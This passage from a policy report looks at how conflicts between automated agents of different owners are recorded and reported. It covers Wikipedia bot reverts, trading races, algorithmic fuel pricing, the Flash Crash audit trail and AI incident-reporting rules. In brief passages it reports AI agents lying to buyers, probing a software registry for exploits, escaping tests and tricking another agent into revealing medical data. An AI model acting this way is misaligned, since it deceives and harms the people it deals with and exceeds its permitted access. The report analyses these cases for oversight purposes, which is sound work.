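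Wijk and colleagues found that the agents using OpenAI's message board developed rules for sharing tools and avoiding interference, and that cooperation sometimes broke down into conflict. The reviewers could read these disputes because OpenAI ran both the agents and the software that carried their messages. Such disputes would be hard to see if the agents belonged to many different companies, because each company would have the log of its own agent and only the operator of the message board would have the whole exchange.

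## Observation where a shared record exists

In a few places, one party has a record of the whole exchange, even though the programs involved belong to many owners. Wikipedia keeps every edit made by every editing program, or bot. Stock exchanges keep the messages that trading programs send them, and German petrol stations have to report their price changes to a public authority. Most of the research on these records predates today's AI agents and concerns much simpler software, so we can't use it to estimate how often agents conflict now. It does show what people find when they read a record that covers all sides, and how much of what they find the participants already knew.

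### Bots that undo each other's edits

Volunteers run bots on Wikipedia to do repetitive jobs such as repairing links and removing vandalism. Anyone can look up what a bot changed, when, and in which article. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) used this edit history to study 1,549 bots in 13 language editions between 2001 and 2010. They linked each bot to a human owner and counted reverts, which are edits that restore an earlier version of a page, undoing somebody else's work.

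The counts looked like widespread conflict. Over the ten years, each bot on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with an average of 3 among human editors. Pairs of bots could undo each other's edits for years, typically with about a month between reverts. The share of pairs that had reverted each other did not fall over time, which Tsvetkova and colleagues took as a sign that owners weren't getting faster at spotting the problem. They noted, however, that bots edit far more than people do, and that reverts made up a smaller share of bots' edits than of people's.

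For *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) collected 561,936 cases from Wikipedia's edit history in which one bot had reverted another in an article. The cases came from seven language editions between 2001 and 2016, and most were routine maintenance. Both researchers had been Wikipedia volunteers for over ten years, and one worked for the foundation that runs the site.

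A typical case of one Wikipedia bot undoing another's edit begins with two people who disagree about an article's title. When an editor renames an article, Wikipedia leaves a forwarding page at the old address. If somebody renames the article again, that page leads to a second forwarding page, and a bot corrects it to lead straight to the article. In 2009 one editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and seven months later another editor removed them. Xqbot corrected a forwarding page after the first change. DarknessBot corrected it after the second, which returned the page to how it was before Xqbot's edit. The database records this as one bot undoing another's work, but both bots were running the same code for the same purpose.

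The largest apparent fight was also harmless. Over 20 days in March 2013, Addbot reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots. It was deleting links between Wikipedia's language editions that a new central database, Wikidata, had made redundant, and its owner had obtained approval from the affected communities beforehand.

Geiger and Halfaker could not find a general rule for separating conflict from maintenance using only the dates and names in the database. It helped to know that in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted back on the same page, and that half of all reverts came at least 62 days after the original edit. They then sorted the reverts by more than 60 patterns in the short notes that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples against the actual changes. Two kinds of link maintenance accounted for 95.8% of the reverts. At most 4% were conflicts, meaning that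 the bots were programmed to do opposing tasks, and with some further assumptions Geiger and Halfaker estimated about 0.5%.

Tsvetkova and colleagues found that 46% of the English-language bot pairs with any reverts had reverted each other. This figure seems to conflict with Geiger and Halfaker's results because it covers reverts across the whole encyclopedia, whereas Geiger and Halfaker counted page by page. Two bots that repair links will eventually each overwrite some of the other's work on different pages, without contesting any one page.

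Wikipedia also records bots' total edits, so the rate of conflict can be estimated, whereas incident catalogues have no such total. Reverts between bots were 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles. If 0.5% of those reverts were conflicts, roughly one in 20,000 to 40,000 of these edits involved conflict. At the 4% ceiling, the rate was at most about one in 2,500.

### Two real fights, and who noticed them

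Mathbot kept lists of mathematical topics and wrote its links in a long form. FrescoBot's job was to shorten such links. Every month or two FrescoBot shortened them, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This lasted from April 2010 to October 2012. Every edit was public, but nobody noticed for over two years. The two forms look identical to a reader of the page, so people had little reason to check. When somebody reported the conflict, Mathbot's owner fixed it.

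The other fight was much faster. In July 2016 a fault made CyberBot II delete part of a reference instead of adding a link to an archived copy. AnomieBOT repaired the damage, CyberBot II deleted it again, and the two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages. Several people complained, and the owner quickly switched the bot off. Throughout, CyberBot II described its edits in its notes as rescuing a source. An auditor who relied on those notes would have classified the deletions as helpful, and could have corrected the mistake only by comparing the page before and after each edit.

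Among the conflicts they examined, Geiger and Halfaker found none that Wikipedia's volunteers had failed to identify and resolve. This is evidence against the visibility explanation, at least where there is a public record and owners have to respond to complaints. If owners usually missed conflicts between their programs and other people's, a search through half a million interactions should have turned up some that nobody knew about. Their method weakens this evidence, though, because they identified conflicts partly from edit notes and discussion pages, which favours cases that somebody had already noticed. They also left 962 suspicious reverts unclassified.

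Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the fighting they had measured was over by the time they wrote, because Wikidata had taken over the links between Wikipedia's language editions in 2013. The two studies are now useful mainly as a warning that researchers with the same complete record could describe the same events as years of fighting or as housekeeping. The second description required people who knew what the bots were for.

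### Hostile posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, keeps a similar public record. It has over two million registered agents, according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), and *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 of them for a month. Hostile posts early in a discussion significantly increased conflict in later replies, but agents rarely escalated quarrels with one another and tended to drop out of the discussion instead.

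This measures emotion in text, which is a poor guide to conflict between owners. An agent can be rude about another agent's post when neither owner has anything at stake, and the sales agent in the licence renewal was polite. Moltbook's public pages don't include the owners' instructions, so a reader can't tell whether two agents had incompatible aims.

Agents may not have written everything on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* treats all participants as agents. *Form Without Function* (2026), a later study of the platform, cites a security company's report that calls Moltbook "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". *Let There Be Claws* (2026) warns that the platform's novelty and speed raise questions about validity. If people wrote some of the hostile posts, part of the measured conflict was between people.

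The finding that agents withdraw may still help people searching logs for conflicts. Bots that fight over a page leave a long trail of reverts, but when an agent gives up, as the shopper's agent did when trying to buy eight tents, the conversation just stops. In a log, this looks much the same as a customer losing interest.

### Two pounds at a time

Share trading provides the best-measured example of losses too small for anyone to pursue. A trading firm posts offers to buy or sell at stated prices and can cancel them at any time. When news changes a share's value, the firm's offer is briefly out of date, and other firms' programs race to accept it before the firm can cancel, a practice economists call *latency arbitrage*.

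Suppose a firm's program is offering 400 shares at £5.00 when a price movement elsewhere makes them worth £5.005. Two rival programs send orders to buy, and the firm's own program sends a cancellation. The exchange handles messages one at a time. The first buyer gets the shares and gains £2, and the exchange notifies the second that its order has expired and the seller that its cancellation came too late.

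| Record | What it contains | What a reader would see |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's log | An order and a purchase at £5.00 | A small profit |
| Loser's log | An order and a notice that it expired | A missed trade |
| Seller's log | The offer, a sale at £5.00 and a rejected cancellation | A sale that it tried to stop |
| Ordinary market data | The offer and a sale at £5.00 | A routine trade |
| The exchange's messages | All of the above, with arrival times | A race with one winner and two losers |

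Ordinary market data leave out failed orders and failed cancellations because neither changes the exchange's list of offers. Researchers who relied on such data could see trades but not races. Some had estimated the profits from one well-understood kind of trade, such as the roughly $75 million a year available from small price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index. Others had counted price differences between exchanges without knowing which ones anyone could have exploited.

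Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the missing messages. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, where two of them worked, used a legal power to request them from the London Stock Exchange. The data included every message about the 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion in total. A single clock had timestamped them all, so the researchers could put them in order to within a millionth of a second.

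They defined a race by its pattern in the messages. At least two participants had to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, at almost the same time. Either they were all trying to trade, or some were trying to trade and others to cancel orders. At least one had to succeed and at least one to fail.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, or about one a minute |
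| Most common gap between the winner and the first loser | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that took place in races | About 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Value at the 90th percentile | About £7 |
| Estimated yearly total, UK | About £60 million |
| Estimated yearly total, share markets worldwide | About $5 billion |

At roughly £2 a race and 537 races a day, each share produces about £1,074 in race profits daily, or nearly £27 million a year across 100 shares and 250 trading days. The £60 million estimate is for the UK as a whole, and Aquilina and colleagues derived it from how race profits in their data rose with trading volume and volatility. The worldwide figure extends the same relationship to other countries' exchanges, so it is much less certain.

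The totals also depend on how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous. With windows between 50 millionths and 3 thousandths of a second, the worldwide estimate ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. With the widest window, the share of FTSE 100 trading that took place in races rose from 22% to 44%. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly later than the first losing message, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed their order.

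Much of the cost falls on people who were never in a race. Firms that post offers know that faster rivals will sometimes take the ones that are out of date, so they compensate by quoting slightly worse prices to everybody. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about half a basis point, or 0.005%, of the value traded, which is 50p on a £10,000 trade. No ordinary investor would notice 50p or be able to trace it to a race. Six firms won 82% of the races, so the winnings are far more concentrated than the losses. The study estimates that a market design without such races would cut the trading costs that investors pay through these price differences by 17%.

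Racing to accept an open offer is legal and deceives nobody, so these races are not clearly conflicts in the narrow sense. But they show that programs with different owners can impose a cost on outsiders every minute of the trading day that nobody can measure.

But the example supports only part of the visibility explanation. People had argued about latency arbitrage for years before the study. A bestselling book had called the market rigged, and a lobbyist for trading firms had called widespread latency arbitrage a myth. Firms that lost races received a notice each time, so the missing fact was the total, whereas the buyer in the licence renewal doesn't know there was a loss at all. The exchange already had all the messages, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had used the full set for a study like this.

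### Inferring software from petrol prices

A shared record can be useful even when it omits an important fact. German petrol stations must report their price changes to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, which makes them public. The reports give each station's prices but not whether a person or a program chose them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) worked out which stations had probably adopted pricing software, and then what happened to their margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

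The researchers first looked for structural breaks, which are sudden, lasting changes, in how a station set its prices, such as how often it changed them or how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of the breaks fell around 2017, when pricing software became widely available in Germany. This timing made it more plausible that software was the cause.

A simple comparison of stations with and without software could still have been misleading, because a station might buy software in response to local market changes that could themselves raise its margins. The researchers therefore used decisions at each fuel brand's headquarters as an *instrument*, a factor that affects whether a station adopts the software but should not affect its margins in any other way. If a brand introduces software across its network, a station may get it for reasons unrelated to its local market. The method assumes that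 headquarters did not time the rollout because its stations' margins were about to rise anyway.

Finally, they compared stations facing different amounts of local competition. The percentages below come from the 2020 working-paper version by Assad and co-authors.

| Local market | Change in margins after adoption |
|---|---|
| One station | No increase |
| More than one station | Up 9% |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
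| Two stations, both adopt | Up 28% |

Margins rose only at stations with competitors, and in two-station markets only where both stations had adopted the software. If the software had raised margins just by cutting costs or predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, conclude that the software may have softened competition. For example, if the margin were 8 cents a litre, a 28% rise would add about €1.12 to the price of filling a 50-litre tank.

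Both stations gained from the softened competition and only the drivers paid for it, so it is not a conflict between the programs. The study does not show that anyone planned it, and the researchers knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software firms or fuel brands.

No individual log would reveal the effect that the study found. One station's records would show a series of reasonable price changes, and a driver's receipts would show that petrol had become slightly more expensive. The study could detect the effect only by comparing many stations that sold nearly the same product and reported the same information. Software licences with confidential discounts do not allow such a comparison. The analysis also took time. The software spread in 2017, the working paper appeared in 2020, and the journal version appeared in 2024.

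The inference about adoption may be more widely useful than the result on margins, because it could help companies that don't know which customers are using agents. If customers' behaviour changes abruptly when they switch to agents, for example if they start replying within seconds at any hour, an observer with enough records could estimate when the switch happened without anyone declaring it. Some stations and buyers will change their habits for other reasons, so this would work better for groups than for individual cases.

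### Five months to explain an afternoon

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indexes that were already down for the day fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The Flash Crash, as it became known, was obvious without a shared record, but explaining it was much harder. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, published their full reconstruction on 30 September, almost five months later.

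Their joint report traced the start of the fall to a fund company's program that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Other firms' fast trading programs bought some of these contracts and then began passing them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Each firm's log would have shown only its own rapid buying and selling, so somebody had to combine the logs to see that the same contracts were circulating among the firms.

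The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains why joining records was so laborious in those years. Regulators could ask brokers for details of completed trades through a system called "blue sheets". Separate audit trails covered orders in different parts of the market. To combine records from these sources, staff had to translate them into one format and match them on shared details, such as an order number. Some sources had no suitable details in common, so staff had to link their records by hand, if they could link them at all.

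On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed replacing this patchwork with a single system, which became the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Work on the proposal must have begun before the crash, because 20 days is too short to write one, but the crash became the obvious example of why regulators needed such a system.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | The SEC proposes a consolidated trail |
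| 2012 | The SEC adopts Rule 613, which requires the exchanges to plan one jointly |
| 2016 | The SEC approves the exchanges' plan |
| July 2024 | The exchanges report that the system is fully in place |
| July 2025 | A court strikes down the arrangement for funding it |
| January 2026 | The SEC ends the requirement to collect customers' identities |
| November 2026 | The SEC proposes to take direct control |

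Exchanges and brokers report the receipt of each order, any transfer to another firm, any change or cancellation, and any resulting trade. The system links these reports in a chain with one identifier, so a regulator can follow the order from firm to firm.

Unlike the blue sheets, the trail includes orders that never led to a trade. Investigators need these to detect *spoofing*, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders it intends to cancel. A record of completed trades would omit these orders, just as ordinary market data omit the losers of a race. When one firm's program spoofs another's, one automated system deceives another with a different owner, which is the closest equivalent in share trading to a conflict in the narrow sense.

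A record of the orders does not guarantee that anyone will identify the deception. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with using an automated program to spoof the futures market, including on that day. He later pleaded guilty. His orders had gone through a single futures exchange, which had a record of them from the beginning, yet the 2010 joint report did not mention him. How much he contributed to the crash is disputed.

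The CAT would not have contained those orders either. It covers shares and options on shares, but not futures, so it would also have missed the $4.1 billion sale. Even a consolidated record can miss part of an interaction that extends beyond what it covers.

### What the audit trail costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. According to the SEC, the exchanges' initial 2025 budget was more than $248 million, and the 2026 budget, after cuts, was about $156 million. More than $500 million has already been spent on building the system, according to Mondaq's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model*, a legal commentary on the 2025 court ruling.

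Much of the overrun comes from traffic. The plan assumed about 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the system took in 154 trillion, or more than 600 billion per trading day. Dividing the original 2025 budget by that 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records. Recording one order therefore costs almost nothing, but the total is large because the system has to record every order to find the few that matter.

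The parties have also fought over who should pay. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) reports that a federal appeals court rejected the SEC's division of the costs in July 2025. The court left the system running. The SEC approved a new division in March 2026, and opponents went back to court within days.

For privacy reasons, the trail no longer has to hold customers' names, addresses or years of birth, as of January 2026. Regulators can still use a code to see that orders placed through different brokers came from the same customer, but they have to ask the brokers separately who that customer is.

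*SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the exchanges told the SEC there was "no realistic fallback" if the CAT were shut down. On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to abolish Rule 613, run the CAT itself or through a contractor, and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as before. *Letting The CAT In* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, says the SEC found the existing arrangement hard to administer because it divides control among 29 owners. The proposal is open for public comment until 60 days after its official publication, so Rule 613 still applies.

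The introduction of the CAT would be a poor case for the test described earlier, in which observers check whether the number of known conflicts jumps when a shared record arrives. Brokers joined in phases from 2020, the number of recorded events grew by 41% between 2022 and 2024, and regulators changed their priorities over the same years. Any of these changes could have caused a rise in spoofing cases.

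### Simple programs as stand-ins for agents

The biggest difference between Wikipedia's bots and commercial agents is that the bots' owners are all trying to improve the same encyclopedia. A committee approves each bot for a particular task, administrators can block it, and an owner who ignores complaints can lose permission to run it. Conflicts between the bots mostly come from faults or clumsy instructions. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent have opposing interests in the price from the start, and usually nobody has approved both. Conflict is probably more common between such agents, and harder for their owners to see, so neither the 0.5% estimate nor the volunteers' good record of noticing conflicts can be assumed to apply to them.

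Trading programs are a closer comparison because they belong to competing firms, and one firm's gain is often another's loss. But they communicate only through a few types of orders and cancellations, and the exchange decides whether each one succeeds. Aquilina and colleagues could therefore write a program that recognised a race from the messages alone, whereas a program would also need the price file to recognise a lie about a discount.

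Simple programs also keep repeating the same behavior, which gives researchers long runs of nearly identical events. Mathbot and FrescoBot repeated the same two edits for more than two years, and trading programs race hundreds of times a day to trade the same share. A language-model agent may respond to an obstacle by trying something else, agreeing to a truce, or giving up, any of which would break the pattern that a statistical search relies on. Such a search would more easily find one vendor's agent giving 50,000 customers the same false answer, if somebody had all 50,000 conversations.

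Some of these lessons probably apply more strongly to AI agents. Wikipedia's record was complete, public and full of explanatory notes, and its bots could not deceive, yet the first large study of it misclassified mostly routine work as conflict. People who read agents' logs will face the same ambiguity about purpose, in messages that an agent may have written to mislead. The arithmetic of small losses also doesn't depend on how sophisticated the programs are.

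## What reporting rules ask for

Stock exchanges and German petrol stations keep or supply the records behind those studies partly because the law requires it. No comparable law covers dealings between AI agents. The nearest equivalents are rules for reporting AI incidents, most of which are recent. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had made such reports compulsory for general-purpose AI by July 2025. Some US states have since passed laws, and an industry group has proposed a voluntary scheme. Even if everyone complied with these rules, a conflict would have to fall within their wording to reach an authority.

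### Article 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires providers of *high-risk* AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where the incidents happen. The *provider* is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it. A system can be high-risk because it affects the safety of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its intended use falls within one of eight areas. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* lists the areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

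An incident is serious if a system's malfunction or unexpected behaviour "directly or indirectly" leads to one of these harms:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's shared interests in several countries. A provider that doesn't have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. After reporting, it must investigate, and it must tell the authorities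 before altering the system in a way that could affect the evidence.

Deployers have a smaller role. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, a deployer that identifies a serious incident should tell the provider within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

### A rule with almost nothing to apply to

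The Act required the European Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission released only a draft that September, in a consultation notice titled *AI Act* (2025), and appears not to have published a final version by early December 2026. Details found only in the draft could still change.

Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the rules it depends on. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in the eight areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out that the delay covers Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, a provider can probably argue that it has no high-risk system and so has nothing to report. A lack of Article 73 reports in 2026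 is therefore not evidence that conflicts are rare.

The Act's logging rules belong to the same postponed part. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) explains that high-risk systems must record events throughout their lives and that companies must keep the logs for at least six months. The rules don't specify that logs should include tool calls, changes to an agent's memory or tasks passed between agents. Six months may also be too short for an attack that builds up gradually. It would be too short for the licence renewal, because the buyer is most likely to notice the missing discount at the next renewal, a year later.

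### Who would have to report the licence renewal

Even if both companies were in the EU and all the postponed rules were in force, nobody would have to report the false statement about the discount. Buying and selling office software is not in any of the eight areas, so neither agent is high-risk.

The loss would not count as serious harm even if the agents were high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft, property damage is serious if the property can no longer serve its purpose, and the damage should exceed 5% of the purchase price. The buyer overpaid by $40, or 10%, on a $400 licence, but the software works perfectly. Repeating the lie 50,000 times would not clearly change this, although the draft says the scale and monetary value of harm should generally count. The rule on widespread infringements covers only cases that are also serious incidents, and it protects the interests of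 individuals, whereas these buyers are companies.

In an invented version with a much worse outcome, an ambulance service has an agent that dispatches its vehicles and also buys map licences, for up to $420 each. The licence that includes live road closures costs more than that, so the vendor's sales agent falsely says that the $400 licence includes them. The dispatch agent buys the $400 licence and later sends an ambulance towards a closed bridge, and the patient dies. Dispatching ambulances is a high-risk use under the Act, but selling maps is not.

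| Party | Software renewal, $40 lost | Map licence, patient dies |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | No duty | Tell the maker of its agent within 24 hours, then the authorities |
| Maker of the buyer's agent | No duty | Report within 10 days and investigate |
| Vendor | No duty | No duty under Article 73 |
| Maker of the sales agent | No duty | No duty under Article 73 |
| Maker of a very large model behind either agent | No duty | Possibly a report to the EU's AI Office, if it learns of the death |

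The authorities would probably learn of the death but might not learn of the conflict between the agents. The maker of the dispatch agent can find the false claim in its own agent's log and compare it with the vendor's product description. But Article 73 gives the maker no right to demand the vendor's log or the sales agent's instructions, which would help to show whether the claim was a lie or a mistake. The maker could most easily report that the dispatch agent relied on incomplete map data. That would be accurate, but anyone counting conflicts between agents from such reports would miss this one.

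The duties can also shift between parties. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) notes that a company becomes a provider if it creates its own agent for a high-risk purpose. An ambulance service that created its own agent would therefore be reporting itself. For AI that helps to run water, gas or electricity supplies, the draft leaves most incidents to other EU reporting laws and applies Article 73 only to breaches of fundamental rights.

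If both agents were high-risk, both makers would have to report, possibly to authorities in different countries. National authorities must notify the Commission of every serious incident, so the Commission could receive both accounts, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to compare them.

### Does the draft assume one system and one event?

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz argue in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (January 2026) that the draft guidance assumes a single faulty system and a single occurrence. Two of the three work at the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems interact. The paper's examples are the Flash Crash, where harm came from many rapid interactions, and the spying campaign that hackers had divided into harmless-looking tasks, where harm accumulated. It calls for the guidance to state that interaction between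 systems can cause unexpected behaviour.

The wording gives them some support. The Act refers to an incident or malfunction of "an AI system". The OECD's definition, which the Commission quotes in a footnote to the draft, covers "one or more AI systems" and a "series of events". The draft gives four examples of indirect harm, such as a doctor making a wrong diagnosis after an AI system misreads a scan. In all four, the system's output affects a decision by a person or an organisation, and no second AI system is involved.

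However, "directly or indirectly" covers more than the criticism suggests. The European Commission's draft treats an incident as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it, or probably would not have. More than one system can meet this test. The ambulance would have taken another route if the sales agent had not made its false claim, or if the dispatch agent had checked it. The sales agent's claim can therefore still count as a cause even though the dispatch agent was also involved.

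The test works less well when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose two map vendors' agents had both made the same false claim about road closures. If either claim had been accurate, the dispatch agent might still have relied on the other, so on a strict reading neither claim caused the death. The draft also excludes harm resulting from "unexpected errors by the system-users", but doesn't make clear whether another company's agent counts as a user. That gives a provider an argument for not reporting the harm.

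The European Commission's later draft guidelines on high-risk systems partly address the criticism. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), they treat several linked agents as one system if their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. This would help with agents that share a purpose, but it is less useful for agents that belong to a buyer and a seller, whose purposes conflict.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues have a stronger case when they object that the draft gives users, researchers and whistleblowers no way to file reports. It assigns duties to providers, deployers and public authorities. An outsider who noticed that 50,000 customers had received the same false answer would have no defined way to report it under Article 73.

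Adding a sentence about interactions would therefore make the guidance clearer, and it might help investigators recognise the conflict in the ambulance case. It would not make anyone report the $40 renewal, which falls outside Article 73 because of what the agents are used for and because the harm is too small.

### The case for a high threshold

The Commission defends a high threshold on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. This would be a practical problem because the Act gives an authority seven days from each notification to take appropriate measures.

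Suppose agents of different owners complete 10 million deals a year and 1% end with one side suspecting a false statement. Reporting every suspicion would produce 100,000 reports. If one suspicion in a hundred were correct, 99,000 of the reports would concern honest mistakes, hard bargaining or misunderstandings. The authority could not tell which reports were correct from the buyers' logs alone. Its staff would have less time for cases where people had died.

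This is a good argument against requiring a report of every disputed sale, but a weaker one against requiring a single report of a pattern, such as one vendor's agent giving thousands of customers the same false answer. According to the Commission's draft, Article 73 should help authorities spot harmful patterns early, but a pattern made up entirely of small losses may never cross the threshold.

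### The separate duty for the largest models

Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", have a separate duty that already applies. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, so it is somewhat unclear what model providers have to report.

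The attack on Hugging Face shows how unclear it is which incidents must be reported. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, think the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover it, because nobody was hurt and the attack didn't disrupt critical infrastructure or seriously damage property. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose AI models do count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding. If lawyers disagree about whether an attack this serious is reportable, an agent's lie about a discount falls well below the threshold.

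Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed nothing formal about its agents' activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Outside researchers said the agents had looked for a way to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and described the agents' tasks as harmless.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents used a German wiki as a message board. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* gives the researchers' count of 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. It says the Commission, asked about the wiki on 7 September, confirmed it had received an incident report from OpenAI. Euractiv says OpenAI never reported the wiki. The Commission's spokesman declined to say when the report had arrived, so both accounts could be right if the Commission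 meant the Hugging Face report.

The Commission also learns of incidents outside formal reports. Officials quoted in CNA's *EU says necessary to monitor high risk AI systems* said in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about incidents before disclosing them publicly. But Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission later asked both companies how many incidents there had been. The Commission therefore lacked a reliable count of the most serious failures at two well-known companies over which it has legal powers.

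Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice for these models must consider near misses when they reassess their risks, but they have to report only serious incidents (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). A company could therefore hold a useful record of smaller failures that no outsider sees.

### California and the industry's proposal

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Fischer and Presta say it gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Laws in New York and Illinois will shorten the normal limit to 72 hours from the beginning of 2027, and they define these incidents in essentially the same way. Fischer and Presta call the definition narrow and say that none of the known cases of agents breaking out of tests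 has clearly met it. The vendor and the buyer are not frontier developers, so they would have no duty under SB 53 even in the ambulance case.

A proposal from the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, covers a wider range of companies. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes the alliance's draft of a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report certain near misses as well as incidents, and would keep the agent's prompts, actions, permissions and credentials as evidence. They would publish a preliminary account, where appropriate, within 30 days of the first confidential report and describe their repairs within 90 days of it.

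| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Time limit for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | One of the listed harms | 2, 10 or 15 days |
| Article 55 | Providers of the largest models | A serious incident, with an uncertain threshold | "Without undue delay" |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident | 24 hours or 15 days |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Unauthorised access, a breach of confidential information, or continued probing of a live system after its operator suspects the activity is unauthorised | Four business days |

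SAFE would not cover the renewal either, because the sales agent did not break into anything or reveal any secrets. SAFE could cover some other conflicts in which nobody is hurt. In Microsoft's test network, for example, one agent tricked another into revealing its owner's medical schedule, which would probably count as a breach of confidential information.

SAFE members would also have to notify affected organisations as soon as possible. For conflicts between agents, this could matter more than the report to the exchange, because it would alert the party that holds the other log. OpenAI and Hugging Face identified their shared incident only after OpenAI got in touch about stolen credentials.

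An Nvidia executive compared the evidence SAFE would collect to an aircraft's flight recorder. After a collision between two aircraft, investigators need both recorders. Investigators of a conflict between two companies' agents would likewise need evidence from both companies, but SAFE can't require a company that hasn't joined to provide it.

### What an incident report would need to contain

Incident reports about agents need more detail than most public accounts provide. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, group the useful information into activity logs, documents about the system and details of the tools it used. They recommend that a report include a redacted log, the exact version of the agent and a description of its tools. Developers would keep the full log for investigators, along with a record of each tool's state, such as the contents of a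 shopping cart, before, during and after the event.

Their list of useful information has no separate entry for other agents. The sales agent's reply in the renewal would come under "external information", the same heading as the text of a web page. An investigator would see what the purchasing agent had read and could conclude that it had relied on poor information. The list would not prompt the investigator to ask who had instructed the sales agent, or whether the sales agent had a reason to mislead.

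Pustozerova and colleagues include much more about other agents. Their paper draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, and covers incidents in which someone attacks or compromises an agent. They recommend recording:

- every message exchanged between agents
- the identity and permissions that each agent was using
- the chain of delegation, back to the person or agent that started the task
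- which agents the designers had planned to involve, and which took part
- the protocols that coordinated them

These details would be very useful for a system with one owner, who can supply them all. In the renewal, the buyer could supply every message and its own agent's chain of delegation, but nothing from the vendor's internal records. Neither list has a separate entry for who owned the other agent, or a step for checking the other side's claims against that side's records, which would require its cooperation.

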